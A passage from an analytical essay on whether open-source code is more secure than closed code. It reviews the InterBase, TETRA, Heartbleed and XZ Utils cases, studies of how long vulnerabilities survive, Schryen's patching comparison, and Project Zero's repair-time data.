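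The account may not have been hard to find without the source. Starkey pointed out that anyone who listed the readable text in the binary would have seen two words that did not belong in a database engine. Coolbaugh (2001), in LWN's *Security*, added that anyone who had worked on the code at Borland might have known about the account and sold or misused the information. She thought this risk was greater than the risk that an attacker had found the account in the published source during the second half of 2000. She could not measure either risk, though the closed period lasted more than ten times as long. CERT/CC had no reports of attacks when it published. The evidence is even poorer for TETRA, because eavesdropping on TEA1 leaves no trace. In both cases, the discovery date is only the date when someone honest reported the flaw.

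Both cases also involve deliberate flaws, which can be unusually easy to recognise. A fixed password in source code needs little interpretation, and Midnight Blue found a step in TEA1 whose only purpose was to weaken the key. A careful author can hide a back door better than Borland did, as somebody later did in the open-source program XZ Utils. Parcel's missing check would be much harder to spot than the flaws in InterBase and TETRA, so quick discovery in these two cases is weak evidence of how quickly readers find ordinary mistakes.

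Since the flaws were deliberate, someone inside must have known about them at the start. Borland's engineers had the source for the whole period, although Starkey's *Retraction* (2001) withdrew an earlier claim that current staff had known of the account when it was created. Manufacturers had TEA1's design for over two decades and either missed the weakness or kept quiet about it, as their agreements with ETSI required. Access to the internals was not enough in either case while everyone who had it worked for the producer or was bound to secrecy.

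Outsiders found TETRA's flaws while it was still closed, so it is better evidence of how secrecy hinders each side than of the benefits of openness. Honest researchers needed outside funding, rare skills and most of a year to reach the point where a reader of a public standard would have started. Meijer and colleagues argue that the restrictions hindered scientists more than spies, who could steal the specification and had less reason to worry about the law. If they are right, λ was larger for defenders than for attackers, and Anderson's two effects no longer cancel. Secrecy also seems to have discouraged people from studying the parts of TETRA that were public. The researchers were surprised that one of the most severe flaws could have been found without the secret algorithms.

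A fairer test would take every program that went from closed to open, including those in which nobody found a flaw, and count the flaws discovered over equal periods before and after the change. It would also need to measure how many people were looking.

InterBase took 23 days from discovery to announcement and TETRA took over 19 months from report to public notice, but this difference can't be attributed to openness either. Removing InterBase's account required deleting two words from one company's program, whereas TETRA's flaws affected radios from many manufacturers and some were in the shared design. Openness did change who could write the repair. Starkey could protect Borland's customers while Borland wasn't answering the telephone, but police forces with vulnerable radios had to wait for the manufacturers.

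## Heartbleed and XZ Utils: how long flaws survive in open code

InterBase and TETRA contained deliberate flaws that stood out once outsiders could examine them. Heartbleed was an accidental flaw in code that anyone could read from the start, yet it went unreported for more than two years. The backdoor in XZ Utils, ten years later, was deliberate and well hidden, but an engineer caught it within five weeks. Studies of thousands of flaws in open code suggest that Heartbleed's two-year delay was ordinary and that the XZ Utils backdoor was caught so early by luck.

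### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that web servers and many other programs use to encrypt their traffic. Version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012, added a "heartbeat" that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and get back that byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords or the private key with which the server proved its identity. Parcel lacks the same check, but it writes past the end of a block of memory rather than reading past it.

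A contributor wrote the code that caused Heartbleed, and an OpenSSL core developer reviewed it and added it to the public repository on 31 December 2011. Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported the flaw on 1 April 2014, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently within days. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw and released a repaired version on 7 April, six days after Mehta's report. By then, 828 days had passed since the mistake entered the repository and 754 since the first affected release.

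Mehta found the flaw by reading the source. Codenomicon's engineers found it while improving a tool that sends malformed messages to a program and examines the replies. They probably didn't need the source, since this method works just as well on closed software. Flaws in Apple's encryption code and in GnuTLS, another open-source library, had made news in the preceding weeks, which may explain why both teams looked at the same time after two years in which neither had.

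Hardly anyone was paid to look for flaws in OpenSSL. It had a handful of regular developers, only one of them full time, and Steve Marquess, who ran its foundation, said that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. Raymond's argument about eyeballs requires many co-developers as well as many users, and OpenSSL had many users but few developers. In April 2014, after Heartbleed was disclosed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others pledged it more than $3 million over three years, and it then paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. OpenBSD's developers and Google each started their own version of the library, which the licence had allowed them to do for years.

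### Schannel, the closed counterpart

On 11 November 2014, seven months after Heartbleed, Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Schannel, the closed component that Windows uses to encrypt its traffic. An attacker who sent specially made packets to a Windows server might run commands on it, which is worse than reading its memory. Researchers who compared the patched binary with the old one soon traced the flaw to another missing size check, in code that handled digital signatures. Microsoft said its own staff had found the flaw during a security review, the kind of paid inspection that Lipner had defended as an alternative to volunteer readers.

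The same sort of mistake got past the developers of both an open and a closed encryption library. Nobody outside Microsoft can look up when the Schannel flaw was introduced, so it is not known which library's mistake lasted longer. The patch covered every version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, the oldest from 2003, so the flaw may have been eleven years old, or a later update may have introduced it. On the same day, Microsoft patched a different Windows flaw that an IBM researcher had found and judged to be at least 19 years old. Even with exact dates, two flaws remembered for their severity would be a poor sample of the flaws in the two libraries.

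### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful patches. The next year several unfamiliar accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work, and Jia Tan became a maintainer. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained a back door. On some Linux systems the program that accepts remote logins indirectly loads a library from XZ Utils, so the back door let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems without logging in.

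People who read the public repository saw only part of this. It contained the malicious program, but compressed and disguised as test data, among the damaged files that a compression project keeps for testing. The script that unpacked the program and built it into the library was only in the release archive, the bundle of files that Linux distributions download and compile. Release archives often contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so an extra script didn't look odd. Anyone could have opened the archive too, but people who follow a project's changes normally read the repository.

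Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring performance on a test edition of Debian Linux when he noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to the XZ library and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release. By then the affected versions were mostly in test editions of Linux and had reached few machines in ordinary use.

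Freund could have noticed slow logins in a closed program as well. The source became useful at the next step, when he compared the release archive with the repository, found the extra script and traced it to the disguised test files. His first public message could therefore explain how the back door got into the library. Its behaviour there was harder to establish, because its author had never published the source for that part and people had to study the binary. Other programmers reviewed everything Jia Tan had contributed since 2021 and found, among other things, a stray full stop that had silently disabled a protective feature. In a closed product, only the producer could have searched the history, and the suspect would have been one of its employees.

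A better-written back door might not have slowed logins enough for anyone to notice, and could then have spread to the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody had become suspicious enough to stop the release during two years of public development under Jia Tan's name.

### How researchers date a flaw

A repair leaves a dated record, but someone who introduces a flaw by mistake doesn't know to record it, so researchers have to work out the date afterwards. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter did this by hand for 140 OpenBSD flaws reported between 1998 and 2005, searching old versions for the first one that contained each flaw. Of these, 87 were already present in version 2.3, the earliest they studied. They measured the lifetime of those 87 from that version's release, though some of the code was older, to the report or the first repair, whichever came first. Their result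 therefore reflects almost entirely how long flaws took to discover. It is also a minimum, since some flaws in version 2.3 had yet to be found.

Larger studies need an automatic way to date flaws. Version-control systems, which store developers' code, record when each line last changed. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), looked up the lines that each repair altered or deleted and took the most recent date among them. This again gives a minimum age for the flaw, because someone may have edited the line for another reason long after the flaw arrived. Repairs that only added lines, 23% of the total, had no earlier date to look up, so Li and Paxson left them out. This omission matters because repairing a missing check like Parcel's may require only new lines, and *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that developers mostly remove flaws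 by adding code that checks inputs. The same study found that a vulnerability takes at least four contributing changes on average, so a single date of introduction is partly a convention.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, tested Li and Paxson's method on 1,171 flaws whose origins developers or other researchers had already traced. The method gave lifetimes that were 347 days too short on average. They instead estimated each flaw's origin from a weighted average of the dates of all the lines that a repair removed or was inserted next to, which gave lifetimes 117 days too long on average. The error for a single flaw can easily exceed two years, so this method works only for groups of flaws.

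Two recent studies measure how long flaws last without guessing from edited lines. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, counted the time from the release of a package's first vulnerable version to the release of its first repaired one. They also wanted to measure the time from disclosure to repair, but many reports lacked a disclosure date, and others gave one that fell after the repaired version's release. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used the notes that Linux developers often include in a repair to identify the earlier change that caused the problem. Her data cover bugs of every kind, and only 158 of them have an official vulnerability number.

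| Study | Sample | Clock runs from | Clock runs to | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | 87 flaws in OpenBSD 2.3 | release of version 2.3 | report or first repair | median at least 961 days |
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 flaws in 682 projects | latest earlier edit of the repaired lines | repair | over 3 years for a third of flaws (minimum) |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 flaws in 11 large projects | estimated introduction | last repair | mean 1,501 days, median 1,078 |
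| Akhavani and colleagues | packages from 8 public collections | first vulnerable release | first repaired release | mean 847 to 1,473 days, by collection |
| Qu | 125,183 Linux kernel bugs | change named by the repairer | repair | mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |

*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) uses "lifetime" differently. It counts from when a flaw's official number first appears in public, by which time somebody has already found the flaw, and it excludes cases that took a year or more. Its median of only 34 days therefore doesn't contradict the other figures.

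### What the lifetimes say about discovery

Most of these lifetimes run until the flaw was repaired, but the few weeks spent writing a repair make little difference to lifetimes of several years. Heartbleed lasted 828 days, less than the median of 1,078 that Alexopoulos and colleagues found. For OpenSSL alone they calculated a mean of 2,602 days, or about seven years, so most of the library's known flaws lasted longer than Heartbleed. The XZ Utils flaw lasted 34 days, and on the curve that they fitted to their data, only about 2% of flaws disappear that soon.

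That curve is exponential, which means that a flaw has about a 22% chance of being found and repaired in any year, however long it has already been there. In Anderson's model, by contrast, the obvious flaws are found first and the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. This effect may be present but not visible in the data, because a flaw can't be older than the program, which cuts off the longest lifetimes.

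Readers of open code don't seem to find dangerous flaws any sooner than minor ones. Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between a flaw's severity and its lifetime (−0.06, where 0 means none). They did find that memory errors such as Heartbleed lasted a median of 781 days, more than three times the 230 days for flaws that allow the most common attacks on website databases. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw within Linux, Firefox or Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome. They attributed the overall difference to some types of flaw being more common in some projects than in others.

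Raymond's claim holds up better for ordinary bugs. Half of the Linux bugs in Qu's data were gone within about eight months, and the mean lifetime was 2.1 years. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' test data, the mean lifetime was 3.6 years for 885 Linux vulnerabilities whose origins people had traced. The two samples cover different periods, but the gap is what one would expect if users run into ordinary bugs while somebody has to look for vulnerabilities.

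It is harder to tell whether discovery is getting faster. Qu reports that within a year, developers had fixed 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 but none of those introduced in 2010, and calls this real progress. But Linux developers seldom named the change that had caused a bug in 2010, so her data lack most quick repairs from that time. By contrast, Akhavani and colleagues found that the mean lifetime of flaws rose from 1,056 to 1,956 days over their study period, and infer that flaws persist longer even though more people are contributing.

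That inference is doubtful too. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that lifetimes were rising, by about 43 days a year, but the rise closely matched the increasing age of the code. A more thorough search can also raise the average, because it turns up flaws that people had missed for years. The AI tools that are finding very old flaws in 2026 should have this effect. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered whether developers were clearing such a backlog, but thought it unlikely because the distribution of lifetimes had kept the same shape. They also saw no drop in the lifetimes of Linux memory flaws after automated testing tools became common around 2016, although many bugs that those tools catch early never get a vulnerability number.

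Counting new reports about the same old code avoids the problem of ageing programs. Reports of flaws already present in OpenBSD 2.3 fell from 58 in the first half of Ozment and Schechter's study period to 28 in the second. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. Searching open code appears to gradually reduce the number of flaws left in it, but Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure whether people were also searching less hard.

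How many people look for flaws, and who pays them, might matter more than whether they can read the source code. Known flaws in Chromium, which Google funds, lasted 758 days on average, less than a third as long as those in OpenSSL. But Alexopoulos and colleagues advise against comparing projects this way, because Chromium's developers may just replace old code more often.

No comparable figure exists for closed software. These methods all require old versions or a record of changes that outsiders can inspect, and Li and Paxson warn that their findings might not apply to closed programs. Publishing the source doesn't by itself expose vulnerabilities quickly, since those in large open projects typically go undiscovered for years. The same flaws might have taken even longer to find in closed code, as they would in Anderson's model, but testing that would require Microsoft or another producer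 to open its records.

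## Schryen's comparison of 17 open and closed programs

In his 2011 study, Schryen measured the share of published flaws that remained unpatched in eight open and nine closed programs. Outsiders can check this even for closed software, although they can't date the origin of its flaws. The median share was 17.6% for the open programs and 30.4% for the closed ones. Schryen nevertheless concluded that open and closed software don't differ significantly in this respect, and that the individual producer's policy matters more than whether the public can read the source. His sample was too small to show that the two kinds are alike, and his figures don't measure how quickly flaws were patched. Researchers who measured patching speed for operating systems found that open-source producers released patches five to nine days sooner on average, but this difference may be due to chance.

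### The programs and the count

Browsers face different threats from databases, so a fair comparison needs programs that do the same job. Schryen assumed that most attacks arrive over the internet and chose six types of program, some for personal computers and some for servers. He picked widely used programs because too few flaws in rarely used ones had become public, and he left out Windows Vista because it was too new.

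He took his list of flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database as it stood on 31 January 2009, and checked on producers' websites and elsewhere that each flaw affected the version he was studying. He then searched producers' announcements and independent databases for patches up to 28 February, allowing four extra weeks because some producers release patches only on fixed days. If he found no sign of a patch by then, he counted the flaw as unpatched.

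| Type | Closed programs: flaws left unpatched | Open programs: flaws left unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7: 49 of 74 (66.2%) | Firefox 2: 34 of 167 (20.4%) |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 15 of 23 (65.2%) | Thunderbird 1: 6 of 110 (5.5%) |
| Web server | Microsoft IIS 5: 40 of 83 (48.2%) | Apache 2: 21 of 80 (26.3%) |
| Office | MS Office 2003: 4 of 99 (4.0%) | OpenOffice 2: 4 of 19 (21.1%) |
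| Operating system | Windows 2000: 117 of 385 (30.4%); Windows XP: 91 of 297 (30.6%); Mac OS X: 20 of 300 (6.7%) | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4: 39 of 264 (14.8%); Debian 3.1: 30 of 207 (14.5%) |
| Database | Oracle 10g: 8 of 63 (12.7%); IBM DB2 v8: 1 of 13 (7.7%) | MySQL 5: 8 of 33 (24.2%); PostgreSQL 8: 3 of 25 (12.0%) |

(For DB2, one flaw in 13 is the only count that fits the standard deviation Schryen gives for the closed programs.)

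The open browsers, email programs and web servers did better than the closed ones. Microsoft Office did better than OpenOffice, and the closed databases did somewhat better than the open ones. Among operating systems, Mac OS X did better than Linux, but both versions of Windows did worse.

The figures ranged from 4% to 66% for the closed programs and from 5% to 26% for the open ones. Schryen thought open-source development might prevent extremely bad patching. That is plausible, since outsiders can send a finished patch to maintainers who are short of time. But the three worst figures are all for Microsoft products, so they may reflect one company's decisions.

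### Microsoft's weight in the sample

Microsoft made six of the nine closed programs, and their median unpatched share was 39%. For the other three, from Apple, Oracle and IBM, the median was 7.7%, lower than the share for any open program except Thunderbird. With fewer Microsoft products in the sample, closed software might well have had a lower unpatched share than open software.

This supports Schryen's view that the producer matters more than the licence. However, Microsoft products have both the lowest and the highest share among the 17 programs. A single company policy can explain that only if it leads to very different results for different products.

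Microsoft could have produced much of the variation in patching among its six products by consistently repairing dangerous flaws and neglecting lesser ones. The database scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and Schryen called those scoring 7 or more highly severe. In Office, 68% of the flaws were highly severe, and Microsoft patched nearly all of them. In the two versions of Windows, 58% were highly severe, and about 30% of all flaws stayed unpatched. In the browser, the email program and the web server, only 36% to 46% were highly severe, and Microsoft left about half to two thirds of all flaws unpatched. For each of the six products, the median severity was higher among patched flaws than among unpatched ones. Schryen suggests that Microsoft didn't think the lesser flaws were worth the cost of patching.

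He saw no such pattern among the open-source producers, but his figures show a weaker version of it. Unpatched flaws had a lower median severity than patched ones in five of the eight open programs and the same median in two. The median was higher for unpatched flaws in PostgreSQL, but it had only three of them. Unpatched flaws were also more severe at Oracle and IBM, which had only nine in total.

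Schryen inferred each producer's policy from its patching record, which is also what he wanted the policy to explain. Programs that change owners but keep the same licence would provide a better test. For instance, Sun bought the company behind MySQL in 2008, so a researcher could compare how quickly the old and new owners fixed flaws in the same open program.

### Why 17 programs are too few

Schryen made a formal statistical comparison only for severity. In the median closed program, 46% of the flaws were highly severe, against about 30% in the median open one. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, he used a Mann–Whitney test, which in effect compares every open program with every closed one. Eight open and nine closed programs make 72 pairs. If openness made no difference, the closed program should have the worse figure in about 36 of them. With groups this small, the count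 must reach 57 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The closed program had the larger share of highly severe flaws in 56 pairs, one short of that threshold. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of software were alike, was 0.06. For the median severity of each program's flaws, it was 0.11. Neither result is significant by convention, but missing the threshold by one pair is hardly evidence that open and closed programs are equal.

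The same test on the unpatched shares gives 44 pairs out of 72 and a p-value of about 0.5. This is little evidence of a difference, but a sample of 17 programs would usually fail to show one even if closed programs in general did worse in 70% of such pairs.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 17, because some of the programs are closely related. Windows 2000 and Windows XP share much of their code and had almost identical shares of unpatched vulnerabilities. The two Linux systems also had almost identical shares. The 17 programs came from only eleven producers, and only four of those sold closed software.

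Schryen chose programs with matching functions, but his tests ignored the matching. In five of the six program types, all except email, the open programs had a smaller average share of highly severe flaws. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to open software about one time in nine. The matched data are therefore only weak evidence that flaws in open software are less severe.

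Schryen also found that flaws became public at a steady rate after release in six of the eight open programs and six of the nine closed ones. Like Rescorla's earlier data on four operating systems, this gives no sign that either kind of software was running out of undiscovered flaws. But some of the programs had been out for little more than two years, and Schryen, like Rescorla, had no measure of how hard people were looking.

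Schryen also found no difference in that rate between projects that accepted code from any volunteer, such as Firefox and Debian, and those in which a small group controlled development, such as Apache and PostgreSQL. The shares of flaws left unpatched also overlap, ranging from 14% to 24% in the first group and from 5% to 26% in the second. Accepting code from more people didn't obviously lead to a larger share of flaws being patched, at least in projects this large.

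### Silent repairs

All these figures leave out flaws that never became public. This affects closed software more because, as Rescorla noted, its producer may be able to hide a repair in a routine update. The data therefore probably omit some successful repairs to closed software.

Suppose Parcel's closed twin has 100 published flaws, 30 of them unpatched, and the company's engineers have found and fixed 70 others without announcing them. A researcher who counts only published flaws would get an unpatched share of 30%. The true share is 30 out of 170, or 17.6%, which matches Schryen's median for open programs. A moderate number of unannounced repairs could therefore account for the whole gap between his medians.

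Nobody outside the companies knows whether there were that many. Unpublished flaws can also bias the comparison in the other direction. Schryen writes that a producer might leave an unpublished flaw unpatched because attackers probably don't know about it, announcing it would hurt the company's reputation, and a patch would show attackers where to look. If the engineers at Parcel's competitor had found those 70 flaws and repaired none, the true unpatched share would be 100 out of 170, or 59%.

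Open-source maintainers don't announce every vulnerability they repair either. Very few of the Linux bugs that Qu studied had an official vulnerability number, although most of the others probably weren't security flaws. A researcher can still find unannounced repairs in the public repository, whereas for a closed program she would have to compare successive binaries and work out what each change was for.

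Studies of repair time have the same gap, because flaws that a company finds and fixes privately have no public report date. Leaving these flaws out makes closed software look slower than it is if engineers fix their own discoveries quickly, and faster than it is if they fix them slowly because no outsider has set a deadline.

### From unpatched flaws to repair times

A producer with a low share of unpatched flaws may still be slow to repair them. Suppose one producer repairs every flaw after exactly a year, and another repairs 80% within a week and never repairs the rest. Among flaws more than a year old, the first has none unpatched and the second has 20%, even though the second repairs most flaws far sooner. Schryen did not calculate repair times because the dates in the database could lag behind the actual disclosure by an unknown amount, and he knew of no complete and reliable source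 for the real dates.

Hoepman and Jacobs had already written, however, that on the available evidence open-source patches came out "almost twice as fast" as closed-source ones, and that this halved the period of vulnerability. They did not measure this themselves but cited *Does Open Source Improve System Security?*, a 2001 IEEE Software article by Brian Witten, Carl Landwehr and Michael Caloyannides. Any evidence behind the figure therefore concerns software from 2001 or earlier.

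Even if the figure was right at the time, the conclusion about vulnerability doesn't follow. If Parcel's maintainers had worked twice as fast, the hospital would still have been vulnerable for about 90 days after the report instead of 110, a reduction of 18%, because it was slow to install the patch. A faster fix also wouldn't have shortened the years of vulnerability before anyone reported the flaw.

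### Repair times for operating systems

Later measurements found a much smaller gap. Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees (2005), in *Software Vulnerabilities*, collected about 700 operating system flaws from public databases, mostly from January 2001 to May 2004. They discarded flaws that affected both open and closed systems when they couldn't establish separate dates. For each remaining flaw, they counted the days from when the producer was notified to when it released a patch. They generally used the date of the producer's public security notice as the patch date.

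Schryen knew both dates for 452 of the flaws in the comparison. Open-source producers took an average of 33.8 days to release a patch and closed-source producers took 42.4, a difference of 8.6 days, or 20%. The standard deviation was more than 50 days in both groups, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from about 18 days faster for open-source producers to one day slower.

For another 170 flaws, the researchers had no date of discovery, so they estimated one. They drew repair times at random from a distribution based on the known cases, within limits set by other dates they had for each flaw. With these flaws included, the average repair times were 34.3 days for open software and 38.9 for closed, and the difference shrank to 4.6 days.

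The estimated dates account for all of this shrinkage. The two sets of averages imply that the additional flaws took about 36 days to repair in open software and 30 in closed software, whereas open software was quicker among the flaws with known dates. Closed producers may have been quicker with the flaws whose history was hard to trace. But the procedure would also have pulled the two groups together if Sridhar and colleagues based the random times on a common average, and they don't specify whether they used separate averages for open and closed software. The 8.6-day difference comes from recorded dates, though it excludes a quarter of the flaws.

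Schryen's comparison used one-tailed tests, which check only whether open-source producers are faster, and these gave p-values of 0.04 for the known dates and 0.10 with the estimates. A neutral comparison should allow for a difference in either direction, which roughly doubles the p-values to 0.08 and 0.21. In the three years with the most data, 2001 to 2003, the open producers were quicker each year by between 8 and 24 days on the known dates. The closed producers were quicker in 2000 and 2004, but those years had too few flaws for this to mean much.

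In *Open Source vs. Proprietary Software*, a poster from the same project, Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees break the larger set down by severity and by the kind of damage an attacker could do. Open-source producers took 34 days to fix highly severe flaws and closed-source producers took 42, which the researchers counted as support for their hypothesis (one-tailed p = 0.09). But closed-source producers were faster to fix flaws that expose confidential data, taking 36 days against 47 (p = 0.07). Anyone who accepts the first difference as real should accept the second too, but it is more likely that a few such results arose by chance, since the researchers made many comparisons and counted any p-value below 0.10.

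The systems' market shares also differed greatly. Sridhar and colleagues cite estimates that closed systems ran on at least 94% of the personal computers in question and open ones on less than 3%. A company with that many customers has to test a patch on more kinds of machine, but it also has more reason to hurry, because attackers have more targets. Either could change the time to patch even if access to the source had no effect.

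In a later journal article, *Vulnerabilities and Patches of Open Source Software*, Altinkemer, Rees and Sridhar (2008) called open-source producers only "marginally quicker". That fits their figures much better than "almost twice as fast".

### How disclosure affects the comparison

Producers of both open and closed programs may fix a flaw faster once the public knows about it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) measured this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using data from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. The data are from 2001–2003, according to Shape of Code (2016), a blog whose author replotted data the team had made available.

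Arora and colleagues estimated that disclosure made producers 137% more likely to release a patch at any given moment. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, a later journal version, likewise reports that disclosure multiplies the likelihood by nearly two and a half. For example, if a producer has a 2% chance of releasing the patch on any day while the flaw is secret, customers wait 50 days on average. Disclosure raises the daily chance to about 4.7% and cuts the average wait to 21 days. This 29-day reduction is close to the team's own estimate for immediate disclosure.

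They also found that open-source producers released patches more quickly than closed-source ones, and that all producers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. They suggest this was because CERT/CC had better contacts with producers and supplied useful analysis. How a report reaches a producer can therefore affect how quickly the flaw is fixed, whether or not the finder could read the source.

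This matters for the operating system figures, because Sridhar and colleagues didn't distinguish between flaws whose details were public from the start and flaws that the finder had reported privately. Suppose open and closed producers both take 21 days to correct public flaws and 50 to correct secret ones. If 60% of open-source flaws but only 30% of closed-source flaws are public from the start, the averages are about 33 and 41 days. That gap is close to the one the researchers measured, even though the producers in this example are equally quick.

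The percentages in this example are invented, but open-source developers do discuss many bugs on public websites, so early disclosure may well have been more common for their software. If so, openness would still have led to quicker patches, but by putting public pressure on the maintainers, as a Project Zero deadline does, rather than by letting more people write the repair.

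## Project Zero's repair times, and fixes that are public before release

Google's Project Zero reports flaws privately and gives every producer the same deadline, so its records allow a fairer comparison of open and closed producers. Between 2019 and 2021, Linux developers took an average of 25 days to repair the flaws it reported, while Apple took 69 and Microsoft 83. The Linux figure is low partly because the count stops before the repair reaches users' devices. Open projects often publish the code for a repair weeks before they release it to users, and by 2026 AI models could turn some of these repairs into working attacks within hours.

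### Open and closed producers under one deadline

By early 2022, producers had repaired 351 (93.4%) of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported in those three years, according to Schoen (2022), a member of the team. They had declined to repair 14 and hadn't yet repaired the other 11. Each producer had 90 days to release a patch, and could have another 14 if it confirmed that the patch would be ready within that extra time.

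| Producer | Flaws repaired | Average days to repair | Repaired within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% |
| Mozilla (Firefox) | 10 | 46 | 90% |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 79% |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 80% |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% |

Linux and Mozilla, which develop in the open, together averaged 31 days to repair flaws, compared with 75 for Apple, Microsoft and Adobe, whose products are mostly closed. This 44-day gap is much wider than the five to nine days that Sridhar and colleagues found for older operating systems.

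However, the open side of this comparison consists of only 35 flaws, and Project Zero's researchers choose their own targets. Schoen cautions that some of the differences may be due to chance. He also suspects that producers respond faster to Project Zero than to other finders, because they trust its reports and know it will publish them.

Microsoft releases most patches on one day a month, which accounts for some of its delay. A patch finished at a random time waits about 15 days on average, roughly a quarter of the 58-day gap between Microsoft's and Linux's average repair times. Schoen suspects that the monthly schedule also explains why Microsoft needed the 14-day extension so often.

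The two averages also end at different points. Microsoft's 83-day average ends when Windows users can install an update. The Linux kernel's ends when its developers publish source code, which distributors and device manufacturers then have to build into their products. If that took another 58 days, Linux users would get their repairs no sooner than Windows users. Debian took five days to ship one important set of kernel patches in 2018, so most of the 58-day lead probably remains on a Debian server.

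Open code's advantage in repair time may not extend to phones. Samsung and Google took an average of 72 days to repair flaws in their Android phones, which run on Linux and much other open code, while Apple took 70 days for iPhones. The Android average covers only 16 flaws, some of which may have been in closed components.

### The 2025 policy and newer figures

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement lists the producer, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis hoped this would alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, so they could adopt the repair sooner. In a Hacker News discussion, *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), the commenter woodruffw objected that a small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could plausibly be security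 repairs. An attacker who saw the announcement could then easily pick out the right one.

The announcements also provide a public record of repair times. In Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, as updated on 3 November 2026, the five repaired Linux kernel flaws took an average of 21 days to fix. The 11 repaired Apple flaws took an average of 52 days, but that figure will probably rise because 14 of the 22 flaws that Project Zero reported to Apple between 25 and 28 August were still open about ten weeks later.

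Microsoft took an average of about 90 days to fix 12 Windows flaws listed in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, but only 8 and 19 days to fix two reported in 2026. Those two fixes show that a closed producer can sometimes match the speed of the Linux developers, but they are too few to establish a trend. Google took about 200 days to fix three flaws in its own BigWave product, while the developers of FreeType, an open-source font library, fixed each of their four within four days.

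Microsoft released its 12 repairs on three days, and Apple released eight of its 11 on a single day. A patch that was ready early had to wait for the others in its batch or for the scheduled date. These averages also reflect only a handful of release decisions, so they are less reliable than they would be if each repair had been released separately.

Project Zero now tries to record when each repair first reached a user's device. For the Microsoft flaws this was the day of release, but for all five Linux repairs the entry is "Unknown". The missing Linux dates are weak evidence of a delay, since ten of the 11 Apple entries are also "Unknown" and Apple distributes its own updates.

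### Writing a repair and shipping it

Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a producer's repair time went into writing the patch. Schoen could work this out for three browser projects, including WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, because anyone can see when a patch enters their public repositories.

| Browser project | Flaws | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release | Total |
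|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |
| All three | 75 | 8.8 | 37.3 | 46.1 |

On average, a patch was public after nine days, and users could install it 37 days after that. If source access helped outsiders halve those nine days, users would get the patch about four days sooner, a tenth of the total time.

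All three projects publish their source code, so openness can't explain why Apple took 61 days to ship a finished WebKit patch while Google took 25 to ship one for Chrome. Google released a new version of Chrome every six weeks, later every four, with extra security updates in between. Apple delivered WebKit repairs to iPhones in updates to the whole operating system. Its total repair time for WebKit flaws was 73 days, close to the 70 days for all iPhone flaws, including those in WebKit. Apple therefore seems to have shipped repairs to its open code no faster than repairs to its closed code.

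Firefox's 17 days before publication include some deliberate waiting. Mozilla holds back finished security patches to shorten the time they are public before release, so its developers may write patches faster than the table suggests.

### What a public repair gives away

Mozilla holds patches back because attackers can read a public repair, as they could with Parcel's, and work out which flaw it fixes. But security repairs are hard to spot among a large project's other changes, and developers used to rely on this. In *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) tested whether developers could do so safely. Of the 14,541 changes in Firefox 3's public record between its release and that of Firefox 3.5, only 125, or one in 116, repaired a vulnerability.

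At first, finding security repairs among the public changes took no skill. Developers often cited a bug number in the description of a change, and outsiders couldn't open reports about vulnerabilities in Mozilla's public bug tracker. Anyone who looked up the number and was denied access could infer that the change was a security repair. On 260 of 300 days, this method would have revealed at least one repair that users didn't yet have.

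After Mozilla began to disguise the descriptions, Barth and colleagues trained a program to rank changes by other clues, such as the author, the size of the change and the part of the browser it affected. An attacker who checked the program's top two suggestions each day would have gained 148 extra days to attack over a 229-day period. An attacker who read two random changes a day could expect to gain 82.

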